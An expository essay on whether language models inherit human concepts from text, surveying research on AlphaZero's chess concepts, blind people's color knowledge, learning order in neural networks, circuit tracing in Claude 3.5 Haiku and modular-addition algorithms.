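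A language model learns from the same words people do. To predict the next word well, it has to pick up the distinctions that writers drew, so a person and a model could get their concept of "seventeen" from the same source.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, points out that writers leave out most of the detail in a scene and keep the facts that people care about. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A model that learns from text therefore starts with a human choice of what matters. Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes human thought, but the case that a model's concepts descend from human ones does not depend on the answer. Even if people form their concepts before putting them into words, a model that learns from the words is learning from those concepts.

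Biologists give the most weight, as evidence of common ancestry, to shared details that an organ's function does not require. For concepts, the equivalent would be a detail that facts about the world don't determine. For example, cooks count tomatoes as vegetables, though botanists class them as fruit. Measurements of seeds and flowers would give a system no reason to group tomatoes with carrots, but recipes would. If a model shares many such quirks with people, it probably got them from people.

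### The case against

Text contains the words people produce with their concepts, but not the mental and bodily processes behind them. Someone who writes "I froze when I heard the footsteps" may be drawing on a racing heart, memories of earlier scares, and brain circuits that evolved long before language. The model gets only the sentence, and has to develop its own way of predicting the words in it. *Language writ large* argues that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words with the things they refer to through sensing and acting.

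A model might inherit some of a concept's content from human text without inheriting its mechanism, just as a pianist who learns a tune from a guitar recording gets the melody but not the fingering. The reverse happens in deep homology, where animals inherit the machinery that helps build an organ but evolve the organ separately.

However, the same objection applies to many of a child's concepts. Children learn about Tuesdays, cousins and electrons largely from what other people tell them, and they don't inherit a brain circuit for Tuesday from their parents. If descent required passing on the circuit itself, a child's concept of Tuesday would not descend from anyone else's, which seems wrong.

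Unlike a model, a child learns words with a human brain, a body, and adults who point at things and correct mistakes. Most children have been afraid before they learn the word "afraid", so they can attach it to a feeling they already know. They have no comparable experience of Tuesday before they learn the days of the week. The case that a model inherits human concepts through text should therefore be strongest for concepts that people pass on mainly in words, and weakest for those that depend on sensation and movement.

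### A chess program that learned without human games

One way to test the case for descent is to look for human concepts in a system that learned without human examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched its network for concepts that chess players use (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

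"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as a rule that assigns a number to each chess position. For example, the rule for "bishop pair" gives 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took many of their rules from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose scoring system people wrote by hand, and added 116 of their own. They then trained probes to predict each number from AlphaZero's activations, at every layer and at many points in training, using positions from human games. They also trained probes on the raw board to see what the network's processing added. Finally, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe could not learn arbitrary values.

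The probes predicted many of the concepts well. They scored above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, from the tenth layer onwards and after 64,000 of the million training steps. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict.

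McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from how many of each piece each side had. The best-fitting weights settled close to the values in chess books, where a rook is worth about five pawns.

AlphaZero cannot have inherited these concepts from human games, so finding a human concept in a network is not enough to show that it came from people. People invented the rules of chess, and the researchers chose which concepts to look for, but the program learned without human advice what helps a player win.

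AlphaZero's choices varied more where no single move was best. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two good third moves, one with a knight and one with a pawn. Of four copies of AlphaZero trained from different random starting points, two chose the knight move about 90 percent of the time, and the other two chose the pawn move almost as often. Human players long considered the knight move slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. This variation is what one would expect if systems converge only where a problem has a best answer.

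Like other probes, these may detect something that merely accompanies a concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's assessment. In all twelve of those where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in a separate search through possible moves, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. The two programs therefore assess positions in similar but not identical ways.

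Human concepts may also be easier to find in some layers than in others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. McGrath and colleagues found a similar drop for some concepts, including threats. The later layers may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

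### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The same approach can reveal concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences it had considered. They looked for a direction *v* that satisfied this condition at each step:

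*v* · (activations in the preferred sequence) ≥ *v* · (activations in the worse sequence)

Many directions might satisfy the requirement, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most of its numbers at zero. They kept a direction only if another AI program could learn the concept from examples and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

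One of the resulting concepts involves moving pieces across the whole board. In the example that Schut and colleagues give, most players would continue an attack on the exposed black king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side. The idea is hard to put into words, so the researchers taught it through examples. Four leading grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried further puzzles based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports how often each grandmaster found AlphaZero's move:

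| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, though the sample is small and the last gain is slight. They saw only positions and moves, not the network's weights, so whatever they learned came from what AlphaZero's concepts produced. Language models learn from people in a similar way, through the text people write. But a grandmaster who finds more of AlphaZero's moves may not have the same concept, because a player could choose the same move for a different reason.

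### What blind people know about color

People who have been blind from birth offer another comparison, because they learn a great deal about color and appearance, largely through language. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgments of how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. Blind children and adults also use "look," "see" and color words appropriately.

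Blind and sighted people's concepts differ in finer details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study that asked about the sizes of animals. Blind and sighted participants alike put the elephant and the rhino above the cow and the bear, but only sighted participants thought that a bear is bigger than a cow. In another study, most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them. A test that only asked for the color of a banana would have missed this difference.

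Touch can make up for some of what sight would provide. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared how blind and sighted people described things and acted them out in silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects people do not handle, but just as often for objects they could pick up. They also listed fewer perceptual details for animals, where the differences between the groups were greatest.

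Brain activity suggests that blind people treat visual words differently from abstract ones. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reviews research in which blind adults' brains responded differently to "rainbow", which they can know only indirectly, than to "rain", which they can feel and hear, or to the abstract word "freedom".

Language can therefore convey much of the content of visual concepts to someone who has never seen. This does not show that text alone would be enough, because blind people also have human brains, touch and hear the world, and talk with people who share their surroundings. But if the variation between people sets the standard for sharing a concept, that variation includes blind people, so a model's ignorance of how red looks does not by itself show that its concept of red falls outside the human range.

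### What text-only models recover

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of human concepts a model can learn from text. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, using nearly the same instructions people had received in two earlier surveys. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

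Six scales measured how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, including the sense of what is happening inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the legs or mouth. Another seven, which did not directly cover the senses or movement, included how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is and how easy it is to imagine.

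People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people and used how well pairs of people agreed as the benchmark. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
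|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models met the benchmark in 6 of 14 comparisons on the first group of scales and in none of 22 on the sensory and motor scales. The researchers also used representational similarity analysis to compare how models and people arranged the words. For the two Google models, the correlation with people was lower than on the first group by about 0.23 on sensory scales and 0.22 on motor scales. For the two OpenAI models, the drop was only about 0.02 on sensory scales but 0.21 on motor scales.

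These results fit the prediction that text passes on some parts of a concept better than others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, compared GPT-3.5's ratings of words with people's. The correlation was above 0.90 for how good or bad a word's meaning is, but 0.38 for how much people experience something through the feet and legs. GPT-3.5 also fell short of the human benchmark on sensations inside the body, which matter for a concept such as fear, but GPT-4 met it.

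Learning from images may explain part of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. On the visual scale, the correlation with people rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, and correlations generally rose more on scales more closely related to vision. But OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ, and Gemini met none of the sensory benchmarks despite learning from images. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, consider such comparisons useful for separating what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses.

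Ratings are an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some human sensory ratings substantially improved models' ratings of other words. The original models may have had relevant information that they did not use when asked for a number, or the extra training may have supplied what was missing. Ratings can also overstate how closely a model matches people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that, for abstract concepts, models matched people better when asked for ratings than when they produced words freely. In the free task, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, although the ceiling was above 0.9. Abstract concepts should be the easiest to learn from text, so this result is evidence against assuming that a model has fully inherited them.

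### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Learning concepts in the same order does not show that a network and a child are acquiring the same concepts. Young children generally distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, proved that a simple kind of network does the same, and that the order follows from the data.

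Their network learns to predict an item's properties. It has two layers of weights and only adds and multiplies, which makes its learning simple enough to solve exactly. In a small example adapted from theirs, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose can all grow. The two animals can move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

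A technique called singular value decomposition splits this table of facts into independent patterns and gives each one a strength. For the animal–plant distinction, each animal counts as +½ and each plant as −½, and a property's score is the sum of these numbers over the items that have it. Moving scores 1, having roots scores −1, growing scores 0, and each of the four individual properties scores +½ or −½. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. That sum is 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3, so the strength is √3, or about 1.7. The distinction between canary and salmon has a strength of only 1, because it helps to predict just two properties, flying and swimming.

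Saxe and colleagues showed that the time the network needs to learn a pattern of strength *s* is roughly

time = (1/*s*) × ln(*s*/ε)

where ε is the small strength that each pattern has at the start. With ε = 0.01, the times are:

| Pattern | Strength | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Oak versus rose | 1.0 | 4.6 |

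A model learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the facts. Saxe and colleagues proved that this holds in general for data with a tree-like structure, where items on nearby branches share more properties.

The network also makes temporary mistakes. Once it has learned the first two patterns but not the third, it gives the salmon a score of 0.5 for flying, the same as the canary. The salmon's score falls to 0 only when the network learns to tell the two apart. Children make comparable mistakes that they can't have learned from experience, such as believing that worms have bones.

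Learning in stages depends on both the structure of the data and the network having more than one layer of weights. With a single layer, the learning time is ln(*s*/ε), which is between 4.6 and 5.6 for all four patterns, so the network learns them all at about the same time and never goes through a stage where the salmon seems to fly.

The match with children has limits. Children learning names often do best with categories of medium breadth, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues can reproduce this only with differently structured data in which the middle categories contrast sharply with one another.

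The result from Saxe and colleagues weakens the argument that a model inherited its concepts from people because it learns them in the same order. Their network learned from a table of properties, with no human text, and two learners could go through the same stages because both met the same kind of data. They also showed that two such networks, trained on the same data from small random weights, end up with nearly the same similarities between items even though their individual units differ. With large starting weights, the similarities can differ too.

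AlphaZero also learned some things in a familiar order. It relied on the number and value of pieces from about 16,000 training steps, and on king safety and how freely pieces could move from about 32,000. Human beginners also start with the value of pieces. But AlphaZero's choice of opening moves developed in the opposite direction from human chess, so a similar order in one part of learning does not imply a similar history overall. In early recorded games, players almost always moved the king's pawn first, and later players tried more alternatives. AlphaZero started by giving all twenty possible first moves the same probability, then narrowed them down.

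### Brain alignment during training

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 language models and 594 image networks with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The image networks processed the same photographs, while the language models read captions. Models that performed better tended to match the scans more closely, as measured by centered kernel alignment. The correlation between performance and alignment was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for image networks. Shen, Zhao and colleagues called the similarity convergent evolution.

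The researchers also examined copies of several models saved at different points in training. In the Pythia language models, brain alignment began to rise after about 1 percent of training and leveled off at around 10 percent. By then, scores on two language tests had reached only half their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance.

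The timing is weak evidence that models need alignment to perform well. A model probably learns which words are common before it can answer difficult questions, and many early changes would precede better test scores whether or not they helped cause them. Alignment in the middle layers also fell somewhat after its early rise, while the models were still improving. To show that alignment is necessary, researchers would have to prevent it and see whether performance suffered.

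Shen and colleagues compare the similarity to convergent evolution, as in the camera-like eyes that evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. This comparison suits the image networks better than the language models, which learned from human writing and were given people's descriptions of the photographs. The same results would be expected if the language models had inherited human ways of describing scenes. To separate convergence from inheritance, researchers would need to compare models whose training data were shaped by people to different degrees.

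### Models that descend from other models

Some AI models do inherit features in the strict sense. Developers often take a base model, which has learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further for a particular purpose. The fine-tuned model starts with an exact copy of the base model's weights. If it keeps the base model's feature for sarcasm, the two models' features are homologous because one descends from the other.

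Relative position is hard to compare between a brain and a transformer, but easy to compare between a fine-tuned model and its base model. Unit 12 in layer 20 of one corresponds to unit 12 in layer 20 of the other, as long as the developers have not changed the design. Researchers can also examine the base model directly if its developers have kept a copy, whereas biologists usually have to infer what an ancestor was like. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model, and both resulting models have a feature for legal threats. If the base model had it too, both probably inherited it. If not, the feature arose after the models separated, perhaps because both companies used similar training data.

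When Shen and colleagues grouped models by which brain regions they matched, language models from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, often ended up in the same group. Members of a family share designs, training methods and, in some cases, weights, so this grouping does not by itself identify which features they inherited.

Inherited features can change during fine-tuning. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 matched the brain scans better than its base model did, while a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 matched them less well than its base model. These scores are for whole models, but a single feature could also come to respond to different texts or affect different outputs. A "deception" feature tested in a base model therefore needs testing again after fine-tuning.

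Developers can also train a new model from scratch on text that another model wrote, just as they trained the first language models on text that people wrote. The new model gets none of the other model's weights, so their features are not homologous in the strict sense.

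## Evidence from a feature's connections

Because a feature's history does not determine how a model uses it, researchers trace the feature's connections to see which inputs and earlier features activate it and which later features and words it affects. They can then ask whether it plays the same role in inference as the human concept.

Two features could both activate on frightening stories but have different connections. One might receive input from features for danger and helplessness, and strengthen features for hiding and calling for help. The other might receive input from words such as "dark" and "scream", and only make similar words more likely. The same texts could activate both most strongly, but only the first feature has part of the role that fear has for people. Biologists disagree about whether similar wiring means that parts of bird and mammal brains share an evolutionary origin,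 but connections in a network are useful evidence of what a feature does, whatever its origin.

### How circuit tracing works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a more readable substitute for part of a language model and traces the connections there. A diagram of the weights between the model's own neurons would be hard to read, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

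Researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's perceptrons. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a perceptron's output from the activations that enter it instead of reconstructing those activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features.

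The researchers build a replacement model by substituting these features for the perceptrons. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. This is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers make two corrections for each prompt. They record which positions the original model's attention steps drew on and hold those patterns fixed. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a perceptron's output. These two corrections make the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt.

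With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

A feature's total input is the sum of these effects. Suppose a model is completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2 to that feature's input. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 1 contributes 3, so the total is 5.

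Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. The default settings cut the number of features about tenfold and lose about 20 percent of the explained behavior. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The resulting diagram is a hypothesis that researchers test by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

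### What the replacement model leaves unexplained

The error terms represent computation that the features did not capture, and they have no incoming connections, so a path cannot be traced back past them. The method shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to that position. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes.

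A more serious problem is that the replacement model can reach the right output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged more over further layers. In one comparison, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps between features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. Collapsing steps makes the diagram easier to read but can hide real ones.

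The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates the problem in a small artificial model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote a path of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the penalty that keeps most features inactive favored this. Researchers comparing concepts may want to compare the intermediate steps that this leaves out. A person may infer from the sound of breaking glass that there is a burglar, and from the burglar that someone will be afraid. A diagram that connects breaking glass directly to fear would not show whether the model makes the same inferences.

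Despite these problems, the method has spread. According to Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, researchers from Anthropic and four other organizations have collaborated to replicate and extend it.

### Adding on a clock in two ways

Connections are easiest to study in small networks that learn a single task. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with numbers that wrap around at 59. Their two main example networks both placed the numbers at equal intervals around circles but seemed to use the circles differently.

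The arithmetic is easier to follow on an ordinary 12-hour clock. Let each number *t* sit at an angle of 30 × *t* degrees, with coordinates (cos 30*t*, sin 30*t*). Then 1 is at (0.87, 0.50) and 3 is at (0, 1).

To compute 1 + 3, the algorithm called Clock adds the angles: 30 + 90 = 120 degrees, which is where 4 sits. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it uses two rules from trigonometry:

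first coordinate = 0.87 × 0 − 0.50 × 1 = −0.50

second coordinate = 0.87 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 4. The calculation multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's, which a transformer can do with attention.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead, which is (0.43, 0.75). This point lies inside the circle at an angle of 60 degrees. The midpoints for 2 + 2 and 0 + 4 lie on the same line through the center, and so does the midpoint for 6 + 10, on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line, and the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do so with absolute values, which a perceptron computes easily:

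first coordinate = |0.43| − |0.75| = −0.32

second coordinate = (|0.43 + 0.75| − |0.43 − 0.75|) / √2 = 0.61

The point (−0.32, 0.61) lies at about 117 degrees, and the nearest number is 4, at 120 degrees. Taking absolute values gives the same answer for both ends of the line. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this step, but the principle is the same.

### The test that separates them

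Both algorithms give the correct answer a score. Clock's score is the same for every sum, but Pizza's depends on how far the midpoint is from the center, and therefore on how far apart the two numbers are. These are the ideal scores for four sums whose answer is 4:

| Sum | Difference | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
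| 5 + 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails on 5 + 11 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the center, although their sum is 8. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network uses several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, while the Clock network got every sum right.

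To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers grouped sums by the difference between the two numbers. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied within each group, then divided the average across groups by the variation across all sums. The result should be close to 0 for Pizza, because Pizza gives the same score to every pair with the same difference. It was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other.

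They also examined how a small change in each number's position would affect the scores. Pizza averages the two positions, so a small change to either should have the same effect, whereas Clock multiplies them, so the effects should usually differ. The effects were 99.4 percent alike in the first network and 33.4 percent alike in the second. The Pizza network's attention gave equal weight to every position in the input, so it could not use attention to multiply.

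Two networks could place the numbers on identical circles, and so get a perfect score from representational similarity analysis (RSA), even if later parts of the networks used those circles differently. Bertram and colleagues' digit networks had a similar mismatch between geometry and internal organization.

### One algorithm at a more abstract level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must therefore be 10, because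 only 10 is on both lists.

This works because 91 = 7 × 13. The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split this way. The researchers propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer down to a group of neighbors. If the answer is 10, its neighbors on a circle in ordinary counting order are 9 and 11. On a circle that runs in steps of 17, they are 27 and 52, because 10 + 17 = 27 and 10 − 17 wraps around to 52. Only 10 belongs to both groups. The number of circles needed grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the clock's size.

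McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers of both kinds and on networks without attention, with one to four layers. In many of these networks, they could replace the first layer's responses with simple waves, one for each input number, without reducing accuracy. When they used 66, which does have factors, the networks favored circles corresponding to exact remainders. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends this research to multiplication, describes their account as unifying all known algorithms for modular addition.

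An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They concluded that the pure Clock algorithm does not arise naturally in trained networks, and that the older tests do not always distinguish the two designs that Zhong and colleagues had studied. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including those two. In both, the signals entering the first layer of neurons formed nearly the same filled disc, as midpoints would, and even the original Clock network had this disc.

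Their results still show some difference, though the names "Clock" and "Pizza" probably exaggerate it. The two designs differed strongly on average in the test of small changes, and some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention responded to the sum of the angles, as Clock requires.

### Choosing the level of comparison

McCracken and colleagues explain why researchers had disagreed by citing the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. Any two accurate adders, even a network and a pocket calculator, match if researchers compare only the problem they solve, but almost no two networks match on every weight.

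A procedure can also be described at more than one level of detail. Two programs can use the same search algorithm but store the items still to be searched differently, and whether they count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many circles a network will learn for a larger clock, but predicting which sums will be difficult for the network requires knowing whether it uses midpoints.

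Claims about human concepts depend on how abstractly researchers describe a circuit. If a model's "fear" circuit doesn't match the steps people go through, a researcher could describe both more abstractly until they match, perhaps as "something that responds to bad events and changes behavior". That description is so broad that a thermostat with an alarm might fit it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing how abstract the comparison will be before they look at the circuit.

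### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model's way of adding two-digit numbers can be compared with the method most people learn at school. To add 36 and 59, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One path works with approximate sizes, where features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results point to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

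The researchers checked these paths by reversing the activations of some features. When they reversed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got the answer. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as a child would. When they traced how the model had computed that same answer, they found the same parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned how to add. A model's description of a human method is therefore poor evidence that it uses that method.

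The model could still have a concept of addition despite the difference in mechanism. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it activated when a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. These connections show that the model uses the feature to add in several situations, as a person uses a concept of addition, even though its steps differ from the school method.

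The level of comparison also matters here. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark's study of how language models represent numbers found evidence of a Clock-like method that tracks several cycles, such as the last digit and the last two digits. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show essentially the same method at high and low precision. Researchers could therefore describe the computation either as rotations around circles or as rough estimates and tables of digits.

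The school method may also be the wrong standard. A person doing the sum in their head might add 60 and subtract 1, or estimate the answer and then correct it. The comparison shows that Claude's circuit differs from a procedure people can write down, but not how far it differs from what happens in a person's brain.

### One concept in three languages

Connections can also be evidence that several features belong to the same concept. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and determined which word the model produced. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the diagrams, 20 were active in all three languages.

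The researchers then changed one part at a time. They suppressed the features for opposites and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a word meaning "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they instead replaced the smallness features with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold" in the prompt's language. They could also change the language and leave the question the same.

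These experiments are stronger evidence than a list of texts that activate the features, because a feature might activate on "small", "petit" and "小" without affecting any answer. In the experiments, the same features contribute to the answer from the same position in the circuit in all three languages, as a trilingual person's concept of smallness presumably would.

This evidence has limits. The swap worked only when the synonym features were about six times their normal strength. Only 10 of the 27 shared features were influential enough to remain in all three diagrams after pruning. The link between opposites and largeness seems to work by changing the model's attention patterns, which circuit tracing cannot follow. The shared features also connect more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

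Another control is to separate a concept from its usual word. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which studies models that write computer code, compares prompts where a keyword has its normal function with prompts where it doesn't. A circuit that appears only when the keyword has its normal function is better evidence of a concept than one that appears in both cases, which probably responds to the word. The study also found that the languages sharing the most circuitry were the same across models, though the amount they shared differed.

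### When circuit diagrams disagree

Two circuit diagrams that look different may describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to predict D. They ran the task with common and rare tokens and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. The circuits differed with token frequency, as if the models had one mechanism for common tokens and another for rare ones.

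When the researchers ran each circuit on the other kinds of token, this apparent specialization disappeared. The connections specific to one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency found different circuits, because some connections are interchangeable and small differences in the data can change which ones the search algorithm selects.

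Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The researchers therefore recommend testing whether circuits can substitute for each other before concluding that they differ.

Other circuits fail this test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another, and that for some pairs of versions, neither circuit works on the other's examples. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and also found circuits that were not interchangeable. Researchers who study "the" circuit for fear may therefore be combining several, such as one for characters in stories and one for users in danger.

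These results make comparisons between models harder to interpret. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic were between 52 and 82 percent similar across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. The remaining difference might reflect different mechanisms, but two searches of the same model might differ just as much, so researchers need a same-model comparison as a baseline.

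A match with a human procedure can also mislead. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the behavior of one small network perfectly, and that several algorithms fitted its computation equally well. A human procedure that fits a network may therefore be only one of several possible descriptions of it.

### The missing human circuit

All these studies compare networks with one another or with a written procedure. Comparing a feature's connections with those of a human concept also requires a map of that concept's connections in the brain, and most concepts have no such map. An fMRI scan does not show which neurons connect to which. Electrodes in patients can show that a cell responds to Halle Berry, but they record from too few cells to show which ones drive that response and which ones use it. By contrast, biologists studying the forebrains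 of birds and mammals could trace the pathways in both.

Researchers can still compare the roles of a feature and a human concept at a more abstract level, because psychologists can test what leads people to apply a concept and what they infer from it. People think that someone facing a bear is afraid, and that the fear will fade if the bear turns out to be a friend in a costume. Researchers could predict that a "fear" feature should receive input from features for danger, and that features for a false alarm should suppress it. If the model's circuit has these connections, that is evidence that the feature and the human concept share a role, and perhaps content, but not that they share a mechanism.

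A missing connection is evidence against the match only if the method could have found it. If the diagram shows no path from danger to fear, one may still run through an error term or through attention.

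## Evidence from disturbing a feature

Researchers can check what a circuit diagram suggests about a feature by interfering with that feature. They can test whether the system needs it, whether activating it is enough to produce the expected effect, and whether anything unrelated changes.

Researchers test whether a system needs a part by removing it and seeing what fails. They cannot do this to people, but strokes and other injuries sometimes destroy part of the brain. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas, who have serious difficulty with language.

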